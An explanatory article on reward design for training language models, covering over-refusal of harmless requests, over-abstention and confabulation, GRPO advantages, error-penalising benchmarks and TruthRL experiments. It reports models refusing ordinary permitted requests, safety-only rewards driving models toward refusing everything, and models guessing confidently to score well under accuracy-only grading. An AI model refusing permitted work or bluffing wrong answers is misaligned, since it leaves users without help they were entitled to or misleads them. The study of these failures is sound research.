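# Reward designs that penalize unwarranted refusal and abstention

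## Two ways a model declines, and how a reward changes them

A large language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Developers first train it to continue a very large body of text and then adjust its behavior in later stages. In one of these stages, reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, a scoring system gives each response a number called the reward, and training makes the kinds of response that scored well more likely. The scoring rule therefore affects how often the model declines to answer as well as how good its answers are. A badly chosen rule can produce a model that refuses harmless requests, or one that makes up answers because "I don't know" never earned a reward.

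A model may decline a request because it is harmful or against the developer's rules, which is a harm refusal, or because the model does not know the answer, which is an abstention. Suppose a user asks how to find a certain person's phone number. If the person is real and the number is private, a model may decline because helping would do harm. If the person does not exist, the model should say it doesn't know of a number. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, built 213 sets of matched prompts on this pattern, each with two prompts that a model should decline and two near-copies that it should answer.

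Researchers use these words inconsistently. *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), uses "abstention" for both kinds, while Son and colleagues call both "refusal". Developers' own rules tend to separate the two. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a public description of how its models should behave, lists factual errors and harmful instructions as separate risks. Its remedies include expressing uncertainty for factual errors, and refusing or giving a safe partial answer for harmful instructions.

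The two kinds of declining are harder to separate inside a model. Son and colleagues compared six models' internal activations on prompts they declined with those on matched prompts they answered, and took the average difference as a "direction" for each kind of declining. At the layer where the two directions were most alike, their cosine similarity was 0.70 to 0.79, where 1 would mean identical and 0 unrelated. Training aimed at one kind can also change the other. When the same researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on safety data, its refusals of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts fell from 26% to 12%, as intended. But the share of general-knowledge questions it declined on TriviaQA rose from 17% to 32%. Its correct answers fell by almost as much, while its wrong answers hardly changed, so on balance the new "I don't know"s replaced correct answers. This was supervised fine-tuning,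 in which a model learns to copy example responses, and reinforcement learning may not have the same side effect. Still, the result is a good reason to measure both kinds of declining even when a reward targets only one.

### Right and wrong ways to decline

For each kind of declining there are four possible outcomes, depending on whether the model declined and whether it should have.

| | Model declines | Model answers |
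|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | Warranted harm refusal | Harmful compliance |
| Harmless request | **Over-refusal** | Safe help |
| Question the model would get wrong | Warranted abstention | Confabulation |
| Question the model would get right | **Over-abstention** | Correct answer |

A confabulation is a confident false answer given when the model should have abstained. Many papers call it hallucination. The two outcomes in bold are the unwarranted ways to decline.

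Over-refusal usually starts when a harmless request superficially resembles a harmful one. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) gives two stock examples from earlier tests: a question about Harry Potter's criminal history, and a shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. It also cites a rank correlation of 0.89, across 32 models, between how safe a model is and how often it over-refuses. Over-refusal is uncommon in everyday traffic and concentrated in requests near the border between harmless and harmful. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), three open-weight models refused 2.3% to 4.3% of 100,000 English prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Some of those prompts may have been harmful, so the over-refusal rate may be even lower.

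That border is partly a matter of opinion. Pattison and colleagues asked 18 model configurations for help getting around rules that were unjust, absurd or wrongly applied, such as a housing policy that discriminates against families. The models refused 75.4% of the time. The researchers regard this as a failure of moral reasoning, but a developer whose written policy forbids helping people break rules could count the same refusals as correct. A reward reinforces whichever view its designers built into it, without settling which is right.

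Over-abstention raises a different difficulty because it depends on the model as well as the question. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, pair the question of who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* with the same question about an invented novel, *Starlight Reverie*. Nearly every model should answer the first question, and every model should abstain on the second. Most questions fall between these two, and the same "I don't know" can be honest from a small model but unnecessary from a large one. Telling these cases apart requires finding out what the model would have answered.

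One way to test whether a model could have answered is to remove the option to abstain. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025), researchers took questions where models had chosen "Unknown", deleted that choice and asked again. The models then got about 66% right, against 50% for random guessing. If they knew some answers for certain and guessed at random on the rest, they knew about a third of what they had declined, and the other two thirds were fair abstentions. The result therefore shows a real but partial bias toward abstaining. When asked why they had abstained, the same models attributed at least 94.6% of these abstentions to the question being unanswerable, which suggests that a model's own account of why it declined is poor evidence.

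Most published measures of over-abstention are approximations. Itai and colleagues define the over-abstention rate as the share of answerable questions on which the model abstains, and one of the measures in Wen and colleagues' survey does the same. Both include abstentions on questions the model would have got wrong, so they overstate over-abstention in the strict sense. Coverage, the share of all questions that a model answers, is even easier to compute, but it doesn't separate warranted abstentions from unwarranted ones.

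### How reinforcement learning changes a model

Reinforcement learning works on responses that the model itself has written. One round goes like this:

1. The model writes several responses to the same prompt.
2. A scoring system gives each response a reward.
3. The training program compares each reward with the average for the group.
4. It adjusts the model so that the tokens of above-average responses become more likely and those of below-average responses less likely.
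5. The next round starts with new prompts and the adjusted model.

Researchers call the model being trained the "policy". Safety work also uses the word for written rules. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024), a "content policy" is a rulebook on which requests count as unsafe.

The two main sources of the scores in step 2 are reward models and graders. A reward model is trained on pairs of responses in which annotators have marked the better one, and it learns to give that one a higher number. A grader attaches a label, such as correct, unsafe or refusal, and a fixed rule turns the label into points. The grader can be a short program that compares an answer with a stored solution, or another language model that answers a yes-or-no question. Mu and colleagues, for instance, have a language model judge whether a response contains "a statement of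 inability to comply". Graders make mistakes, and training will reinforce a mistaken judgment as readily as a sound one. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes that language models acting as judges sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct, even in mathematics.

Many of the experiments on declining use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a training method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. Older methods trained an additional model to predict how well a response ought to score. GRPO drops that model and uses the average of the group instead, which saves memory and computation. If the model writes *G* responses to a prompt and they earn rewards *r*₁ to *r*_G, the advantage of response *i* is

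$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

that is, its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. In the basic version every token of the response gets the same advantage. A positive one makes those tokens more likely next time and a negative one makes them less likely.

A model might respond to a factual question eight times, with two correct answers, three wrong answers and three abstentions ("I don't know"). A binary reward gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, so the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer then gets an advantage of +1.73 and each of the other six responses gets −0.58, so training discourages the abstentions and the wrong answers equally.

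Two features of the formula matter for declining. The first is division by the standard deviation, which, as the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out, gives more weight to prompts on which the scores vary little. If four responses in eight earn the point, each gets an advantage of 1, but if only one does, it gets 2.65. Training therefore strongly reinforces a rare behavior that the reward favors, such as a lone "I don't know", each time it appears.

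A model also learns nothing from a group of responses with identical scores, because every reward equals the mean and every advantage is therefore zero. (The standard deviation is zero too, and programs add a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) mentions.) The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a safety grader and a training run that used it. Prompts whose eight trial responses were all safe or all unsafe were discarded because they gave no useful signal. Training also cannot reward "I don't know" on a prompt where the model never says it, however high the score for abstaining.

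In addition to the reward, the standard GRPO recipe includes a KL anchor, a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, which is usually the model as it was before this stage of training. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. *DeepSeekMath* estimates it for each token as ρ − ln ρ − 1, where ρ is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the trained model's. The estimate is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. A coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty.

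The anchor is meant to keep the pursuit of reward from damaging the model's other abilities, but at the usual settings it guards only weakly against a slide into constant refusal. With one update per batch of samples, the penalty subtracts at most β from the advantage of any token that training has made more likely. Advantages are typically around 1, while *DeepSeekMath* set β to 0.04 and Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, set it to 0.001. Kim and Kumar also mixed harmless prompts, with a reward for helpful answers, into the training data so that the model would not collapse into refusing. Some recipes have no anchor; *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025) omits it for simplicity and to save memory. Keeping a model from declining too much therefore depends mostly on the reward and the choice of prompts.

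### Why declining needs a price of its own

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes a reward that checks only for harm. It is 1 if the grader finds both the model's reasoning and its final response safe, and 0 otherwise. A model that refuses every request gets full marks, because "I can't help with that" is a safe reply to anything. A safe and useful answer also gets 1, but each attempt at one risks a 0. Suppose that four of eight responses are refusals and four are attempts to help, one of which the grader marks unsafe. The seven safe responses each get an advantage of +0.38 and the unsafe one gets −2.65, so the refusals average +0.38 and the attempts −0.38, even though three of the four attempts were safe. Once the model refuses every time, all the scores are equal, so the advantages are zero and only the KL anchor, if there is one, pulls the model back. The Qwen3Guard team warned of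 this outcome, and its own run with the safety-only reward moved most of the way toward refusing everything.

A reward that checks only for correctness has the opposite effect. If a model has a probability *p* of being right, a guess scores *p* on average and an abstention scores 0, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proves that under right-or-wrong grading, abstaining always has a lower expected score than the best available guess. In the earlier group of eight, the five attempts at an answer had an average advantage of +0.35, against −0.58 for the abstentions. Abstentions gain no advantage even when every answer in the group is wrong. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) works through a group of two, one abstention and one false answer. A binary reward scores them alike, so both advantages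 are zero and the model doesn't learn which was preferable. Abstentions therefore get a negative advantage whenever a guess in the group succeeds, and never get a positive one. To change that, a designer has to score abstentions above wrong answers, which creates a confidence threshold, a probability of being right below which abstaining has a higher expected score than guessing.

One flat penalty on every kind of declining won't fix both rewards. It would make a helpful answer score higher than a refusal under the safety-only reward, but it would lower the score for "I don't know" even further under the correctness-only reward.

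## How a grading rule decides when guessing pays

Whether a guess has a higher expected score than "I don't know" depends on three numbers: the scores for a correct answer, a wrong answer and an abstention. Let a correct answer earn 1, let a wrong one lose λ points (the error penalty), and let an abstention earn *a* (the abstention reward). A model with a probability *p* of being right then scores *p* − λ(1 − *p*) on average if it answers, and *a* if it abstains. Answering is the better choice when

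$$p - \lambda(1-p) > a$$

Collecting the terms in *p* gives *p*(1 + λ) > *a* + λ, and dividing by 1 + λ gives the confidence threshold *t*:

$$p > t = \frac{a+\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

| Scoring rule | Wrong answer | Abstention | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| λ = 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| λ = 9 | −9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| λ = 1, abstaining earns half a point | −1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| λ = 1, abstaining costs half a point | −1 | −0.5 | 0.25 |

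The last row matters for anyone who wants to curb over-abstention by penalizing every "I don't know". A half-point penalty makes it worthwhile for a model to answer even when it expects to be wrong almost three times in four. If the penalty for abstaining equals the penalty for a wrong answer, the threshold falls to zero, and any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining.

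Only the relative spacing of the three scores affects the threshold. Scoring a correct answer 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −3 puts it at 0.75, and so do scores of 1, 0.75 and 0. GRPO turns both sets of scores into the same advantages.

The error penalty also determines how many points a model loses by misjudging whether to answer. The average gain from answering instead of abstaining is (1 + λ)(*p* − *t*). If a model overestimates what it knows and answers when its chance of being right is 0.2 below the threshold, it loses 0.4 points on average when λ is 1 and 2 points when λ is 9.

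The rule appears in C. K. Chow's 1970 paper *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, which dealt with pattern-recognition systems that could reject an input instead of classifying it. The system rejects an input whenever the probability of the most likely class falls below a cutoff, which depends on the penalties for an error and a rejection. With the scores above, that cutoff is (*a* + λ)/(1 + λ). Chow showed that no other rule makes fewer errors at the same rate of rejection, provided that the system has the true probabilities, which language models often lack.

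### Why accuracy scores favor guessing

Most tests of language models report accuracy, the share of all questions that the model gets right, and so set the threshold at zero. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that this practice is partly why confabulation persists. The article, published in *Nature* in April 2026, revises the September 2025 preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate*.

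Their argument starts with pretraining, which leaves a model prone to stating plausible falsehoods about facts that follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to abstain on such questions, and many techniques do reduce confabulation. But a technique that replaces wrong answers with abstentions usually replaces some correct ones too. Accuracy then falls, which gives a developer who compares models by accuracy a reason to reject the technique.

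Benchmarks that grade answers only as right or wrong favor guessing, as correctness-only rewards do in training, because a guess might earn the point and an abstention can't. Giving the model a search engine doesn't change this when the search finds nothing.

To see how common such grading was, the researchers looked at four influential leaderboards in June 2025. Two, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, combined existing benchmarks. The other two were SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions). Nine of the ten benchmarks they contained graded answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know".

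The tenth, WildBench, has a language model rate replies to real user requests from 1 to 10, but it may favor guessing too. The model is instructed to give a 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help solve the problem, which would cover most abstentions, and a 5 or 6 to a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations. Humanity's Last Exam also reports a calibration error, which compares a model's stated confidence with how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues point out that this doesn't measure confabulation, because a model that answers every question wrongly with 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero.

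Two OpenAI models show what accuracy can hide. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, Kalai and colleagues got these results:

| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini's accuracy is 4.6 points higher than the more careful model's, but its error rate is 56 points higher, well over three times as high. Even a small penalty for each error, anything above about 0.08, would therefore reverse the ranking.

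### Stating the penalty in the prompt

Adding an error penalty to a benchmark is an old idea. Several national exams have used one, including India's engineering and medical entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT. Test-takers knew about the penalty, but language-model benchmarks have usually applied it only during scoring, where the model can't see it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes printing the rule next to each question. The model sees an instruction to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, because a mistake loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, a correct answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. The *Nature* article calls this an open rubric, and a test that leaves the rule out a closed rubric.

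The penalty *t*/(1 − *t*) is the threshold formula solved for λ with *a* = 0. It is 1 for a threshold of 0.5, 3 for 0.75 and 9 for 0.9. (The preprint misprints the middle value as 2, which would put the threshold at two thirds. The *Nature* article has 3.)

A stated threshold removes a conflict that a hidden one creates. Suppose that a model faces 100 questions. On 40 of them it has a 95% chance of being right, on 30 a 60% chance and on the other 30 a 20% chance. It could answer everything, answer only the first 70, or answer only the first 40:

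| What the model answers | Correct | Wrong | Score, λ = 0 | Score, λ = 1 | Score, λ = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 62 | 38 | **62** | 24 | −280 |
| The 70 likelier ones | 56 | 14 | 56 | **42** | −70 |
| The 40 likeliest | 38 | 2 | 38 | 36 | **20** |

Each habit scores best under only one of the three penalties. If the prompt doesn't state the penalty, the model has to settle on one habit, and a leaderboard with a different λ will rank it below a model that knows no more. If the prompt states the penalty, the model can switch habits and get the best score under all three. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* calls this ability behavioral calibration. An evaluator can test for it by comparing right and wrong answers across thresholds, without asking the model to state its confidence as a number.

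### The SimpleQA experiment

The *Nature* article adds an experiment on whether open rubrics would make developers more likely to adopt a technique against confabulation. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues ran four leading models on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, with default settings, and had GPT-4.1 grade the answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The technique was a consistency check in which the model answered each question twice, independently, and then checked whether the two answers agreed. If they did, the first answer counted. Otherwise, the model abstained.

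The researchers scored each model with and without the check, first on the plain questions and then with an added sentence that stated the credit for abstaining. In the table, each arrow points from the average score per question without the check to the average with it.

| Model | Rule not stated, λ = 0 | Rule not stated, λ = 1 | Rule stated, λ = 0 | Rule stated, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
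| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The first column shows ordinary accuracy, which the check lowered for every model. GPT-5's accuracy fell by seven points, while its wrong answers fell from 44% to 14%. A penalty of slightly more than half a point per error would have made the check worthwhile for all four models.

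Stating the rule also helped without the check. At λ = 1, it raised Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.22, slightly more than the check alone did. Stating the rule could also discourage abstention. When the prompt stated that abstaining earned nothing, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 37% to 46%.

The small gains in the third column come from a second attempt, not from abstaining. Abstaining is pointless when λ is 0, so the researchers replaced the consistency check with a procedure in which the model picked the better of its two answers. The column does show that under an open rubric, a developer could keep the same basic method at every penalty without losing accuracy, though this takes extra computation.

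The experiment also tested higher penalties of 3 and 9. With one exception, the models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not nearly enough. Without the check, all four averaged below zero at both penalties, so they would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. Stating the threshold helps only to the extent that a model can judge whether its chance of answering correctly is above it.

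### A leaderboard that penalizes errors

Since November 2025, Artificial Analysis, an independent AI testing company, has run a public leaderboard that penalizes errors. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, in which models answer 6,000 difficult questions from 42 fields, including law, medicine and software, without search or other tools. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong one loses 1, and abstentions and partly correct answers score 0. The final score is the average multiplied by 100, so it ranges from −100 to 100. The prompt states that admitting ignorance is better than answering wrongly, but it doesn't state the penalty. The grader counts any refusal as "not attempted", so refusing a question because it seems harmful would score the same as saying "I don't know".

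At launch only three of 36 models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus came first with 4.8, although it was less accurate (36%) than Grok 4 and GPT-5 (both 39%). GPT-5 gave a wrong answer to 81% of the questions it didn't get right, for a score of about −10. A model that abstained on everything would have scored 0 and come fourth. Jackson and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest that a later version could lower the penalty to 0.5, which would move the threshold for guessing from one half to one third. But the fourth-place rank isn't a flaw in itself, since it results from the other 33 models losing more points on wrong answers than they gained on right ones at λ = 1.

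Scores have risen steeply since then. In 2026, on the original questions, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* ranked GPT-6 Astra first with 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 second with 43. In October the company removed questions that had become too easy, leaving 3,000. On this harder set, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first, with a score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%.

The leader improved mainly by knowing more. A score of 67 with 79% correct implies about 12% wrong, so Claude Fable 5.2 answered wrongly on roughly 57% of the questions it didn't get right, compared with 48% for Claude 4.1 Opus a year earlier. This increase doesn't show that its judgment got worse, because the question sets differ and a model that knows more has only the hardest questions left to get wrong. But a high score on a test with an error penalty doesn't prove that a model has learned to abstain.

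Artificial Analysis calls this share of wrong answers among all responses that are not correct the hallucination rate, and publishes a separate ranking of models by it. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate on the newer version, at 4%, but LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, ranks third. On the original version, the small model MiniCPM5-1B ranked first with 1%. A model can do well on this measure by abstaining on nearly everything, so readers need to consider it together with accuracy.

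The company's main ranking, the Intelligence Index, uses both measures. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the index and the hallucination rate, subtracted from 1, makes up 5%. A mainstream ranking therefore penalizes errors, as Kalai and colleagues had urged, but this combination can also lower a strong model's score for giving a correct answer. Suppose a model gives 79 correct answers in 100, 12 wrong ones and 9 abstentions. If it replaces one abstention with a correct answer, its accuracy rises to 80%, which adds 0.10 points to the index. Its hallucination rate also rises, from 12 in 21 to 12 in 20, which subtracts 0.14 points. The model would therefore score higher by abstaining, even if it were certain of the answer. If each question instead scored 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for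 an error, replacing an abstention with a correct answer would always raise the score.

### Objections to penalizing errors

Some chatbot users may prefer a rough lead they can check to repeated answers of "I don't know", and GPT-5-mini abstained on 63% of SimpleQA. How many correct answers users lose to abstention depends on the model. When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to guess, its correct answers rose by 5.8 points and its wrong ones by 55.9, so only about one in ten of the extra answers was right. Nearly all of its abstentions had been warranted. Claude Opus 4.5 had abstained on about a third of the questions, and its gain of nine points suggests that it could have answered more than a quarter of those correctly. That is over-abstention in the strict sense. If accuracy-only scoring were the only alternative, correcting it would mean guessing on every question. A lower penalty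 for wrong answers recovers some of the lost answers without rewarding wild guesses.

Choosing the penalty is harder because some wrong answers do more harm than others. A wrong expansion of an acronym does little damage, but a wrong figure for an elevator's capacity could kill someone, so no single λ suits both. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but any threshold between 0 and 1 fits that ranking. The kind of task matters as well. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Artificial Analysis' announcement of the leaderboard, argues that models should never make up facts but that attempts which might fail are useful in coding. But *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes stated penalties for SWE-bench, a coding benchmark. The underlying issue is how easily someone can catch a wrong answer. A failed software test exposes a bad patch at once, while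 a false date may go unnoticed for years.

The reply in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* is that a stated threshold can be arbitrary, or even random, and still give a fair test. A short calculation supports this. Suppose that the grader draws *t* at random between 0 and 1, states it, and gives 1 for a correct answer, *t* for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. A model that answers whenever *t* is below some level *q* has an average score of

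$$pq + \frac{1-q^2}{2}$$

which is highest when *q* equals *p*, the model's true chance of being right. Overconfidence and underconfidence both lower the score, and nobody has had to decide what an error is worth.

Stating a threshold in the prompt settles how to test a model, but not how the model should behave in ordinary use, where people rarely state one. Kalai and colleagues accept that closed rubrics are closer to real use in this respect. A model could follow every stated threshold and still guess too freely when the prompt gives none, so developers would still have to choose a default or train the model to infer the stakes from the request. The three grading categories are also crude. Under AA-Omniscience's grading instructions, a reply that admits ignorance but suggests two likely names counts as not attempted, even if one of the names is right.

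A further objection is that a benchmark changes a model only if the model's developer cares about the result. OpenAI concedes in its summary of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that evaluations don't directly cause confabulation. But the claim is that developers use scores to choose data, methods and finished models, so a scoring rule shapes models even when nobody trains on the benchmark. The paper therefore proposes changing the mainstream benchmarks instead of adding more specialized ones, which had struggled to gain wide use, according to a 2025 Stanford report.

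Developers and evaluators seem to have begun counting errors. Kalai and colleagues cite the "net score" in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, which subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, and Artificial Analysis has added its hallucination rate to its main index. But the SimpleQA experiment changed prompts and scoring without training any model, and AA-Omniscience scores could have risen without the penalty. Experiments that train models with the three scores as the reward, known as a ternary reward, provide better evidence. The formula then gives the behavior that would score best, but training may not produce that behavior. A large error penalty can instead teach a model to decline every question.

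## Training with separate scores for right, wrong and "I don't know"

Training that rewards only correct answers tends to remove any habit of abstaining a model had. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) measured this loss in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* using mathematics problems that have no answer. They had OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini alter competition problems so that they looked normal but could not be solved. In one example from its instructions, a runner's parents promise $10 for the first kilometer of a charity run and double the amount for each further one, but the altered version leaves out the length of the race. Other alterations made a number vague, added an impossible condition or asked about a person the problem never mentioned. Two of the researchers checked a sample and judged 87% of the alterations successful, so the set probably contains some solvable problems.

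The researchers then used PPO (proximal policy optimization), an older method that GRPO simplifies, to train four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on the original, solvable problems. Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer, but only a correct answer earned a point. On three tests of unanswerable questions, all four models abstained less often after training, in some cases by more than 80%. Song and colleagues call this side effect the hallucination tax. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, already answered most unanswerable word problems before training, abstaining on only 30%, and afterward it abstained on 8%.

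As a remedy, they replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, on which only "I don't know" earned the point. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then abstained on 85% of the unanswerable word problems and on 99% of the unanswerable factual questions in a test called SelfAware (one asks where all aliens are located). Without the unanswerable training problems, it had abstained on 9% of those SelfAware questions. Its accuracy on five sets of solvable mathematics problems fell by between 0 and 7 points. With a 10% share of unanswerable problems, the smallest model hardly learned to abstain, and it needed 30%. At 50%, two of the larger models lost about 10 points of average accuracy.

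Abstention is therefore easy to restore, but these tests don't show that the models abstain on the right questions. All five solvable sets were mathematical, and a model that replied "I don't know" to every factual question would have scored 100% on SelfAware. The method also covers only questions that have no answer, so the reward still favors guessing on a solvable problem that is too hard for the model. It requires someone to label the unanswerable questions in advance. A ternary reward avoids both of the method's limits because it scores an abstention above a wrong answer on every question.

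### What three scores do inside a group

The best-known ternary reward is from TruthRL, a method Wei and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. It gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. By the threshold formula, answering is worthwhile when the chance of being right is above one half, and *TIAR* (2026) derives the same threshold. But GRPO uses the rewards in one group of responses rather than the chance of being right.

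Suppose a model responds to a question eight times, with two right answers, four wrong answers and two abstentions. The mean reward is (2 − 4)/8 = −0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.83, so each abstention gets an advantage of 0.25/0.83, or +0.30. On an easier question, the model might give six right answers, one wrong answer and one abstention. The mean is 0.625, and the abstention's advantage is −0.90.

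| Group of eight | Response | Advantage, ternary reward | Advantage, binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 right, 4 wrong, 2 abstaining | Right | +1.51 | +1.73 |
| | Wrong | −0.90 | −0.58 |
| | Abstaining | **+0.30** | **−0.58** |
| 6 right, 1 wrong, 1 abstaining | Right | +0.54 | +0.58 |
| | Wrong | −2.33 | −1.73 |
| | Abstaining | **−0.90** | **−1.73** |

The mean reward is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the size of the group. An abstention scores 0, so it beats the mean, and training reinforces it, only when wrong answers outnumber right ones. Training discourages abstaining when right answers outnumber wrong ones, and when the two are equal an abstention's advantage is zero. Wei and colleagues say that abstaining is penalized in any group with at least one right answer. This isn't quite correct, because the harder group in the table has two right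 answers and training on it still reinforces "I don't know".

This rule is noisy when groups are small. If the model is right 60% of the time, wrong answers will outnumber right ones in about 18% of groups of six attempts. Those groups will push the model toward abstaining on a question it should answer, but over many groups the push toward answering is stronger.

### What the training did

Wei and colleagues trained two small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, on a set of factual questions called CRAG. In one version, retrieval supplied up to 50 web pages with each question, and in the other the model had to rely on memory. The prompt always offered "I don't know" as a reply. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, compared the answers with reference answers. The researchers tested the trained models on CRAG and on three sets not used in training: NaturalQuestions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue.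 The last two require several steps of reasoning.

They compared TruthRL with seven alternatives. One was the original model with no further training. Another was supervised fine-tuning on the reference answers. Two more, R-Tuning and RFT, were supervised methods that included abstentions: the researchers sampled 256 responses per question and, if none was right, taught the model to say "I don't know". RLHF and RLKF were older reinforcement-learning methods. The seventh was TruthRL itself with a binary reward. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG with retrieval:

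| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 5.3 |
| Supervised, answers only | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0% | 1.4 |
| RFT | 45.1% | 48.8% | 6.1% | −3.7 |
| R-Tuning | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% | 15.2 |
| RLHF | 52.7% | 39.7% | 7.6% | 13.1 |
| RLKF | 49.5% | 30.6% | 19.9% | 18.9 |
| Binary reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 20.8 |
| Ternary reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 |

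The binary reward produced the most accurate model but almost eliminated abstention. The ternary reward cut confabulation by more than half and raised accuracy by almost eight points over the untrained model, presumably because both rewards teach a model to use the web pages better. Compared with the binary model, the ternary model abstained 23.8 points more often, answered wrongly 20.1 points less often and answered correctly 3.7 points less often. On net, about 16% of the additional abstentions replaced correct answers.

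Accuracy did not rise everywhere. Averaged over the four test sets, it went up only for Llama with retrieval:

| Model | Correct, untrained → ternary | Wrong, untrained → ternary | Abstained, untrained → ternary | Correct, binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, with retrieval | 37.7% → 44.4% | 54.1% → 18.8% | 8.2% → 36.8% | 52.2% |
| Qwen, with retrieval | 38.6% → 37.6% | 46.5% → 14.6% | 14.9% → 47.8% | 47.9% |
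| Llama, from memory | 32.1% → 31.0% | 53.1% → 20.5% | 14.8% → 48.5% | 36.7% |
| Qwen, from memory | 22.7% → 18.6% | 61.4% → 12.9% | 15.9% → 68.5% | 28.6% |

Wrong answers fell steeply in every row. Whether the trade was worthwhile depends on how much harm an error does, but even Qwen's loss of four correct answers per hundred seems small next to 48 fewer wrong ones. Llama 3.3 70B, a larger model, had less to gain. Its wrong answers fell from 28.6% to 21.0% on average, and its accuracy stayed at about 51%.

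The training also affected abstention on other kinds of question, with mixed results. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the CRAG-trained Llama model's accuracy rose from 83.0% to 84.6%, and it abstained on only 2.7%. The same model trained with R-Tuning abstained on 91% of these problems. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied the ternary reward to NaturalQuestions instead and also found little change on GSM8K. But on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, its Llama model's accuracy fell from 64.3% to 53.4%, while abstentions rose from 2.1% to 28.1%.

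Most of the additions Wei and colleagues tried didn't improve the basic method. Extra points for good reasoning left the score on CRAG the same or slightly lower, as did a bonus for abstaining on questions the model had failed in all 256 trial responses. That bonus did help the binary version, but the researchers suspect that the labels went out of date as the model learned. Training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, instead of scoring fresh ones, did much worse. Its average over the four sets peaked at 12.6 after three rounds, compared with 25.6 for TruthRL, and then dropped below zero.

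The grader mattered more than any of these. When the researchers replaced the judging model with a simple rule-based program, the trained model abstained on about 96% of CRAG questions and got almost none right, probably because the program rejected correct answers with unexpected wording. This would have made wrong answers appear to outnumber right ones in most groups, in which case the majority rule reinforces abstention even on questions the model can answer.

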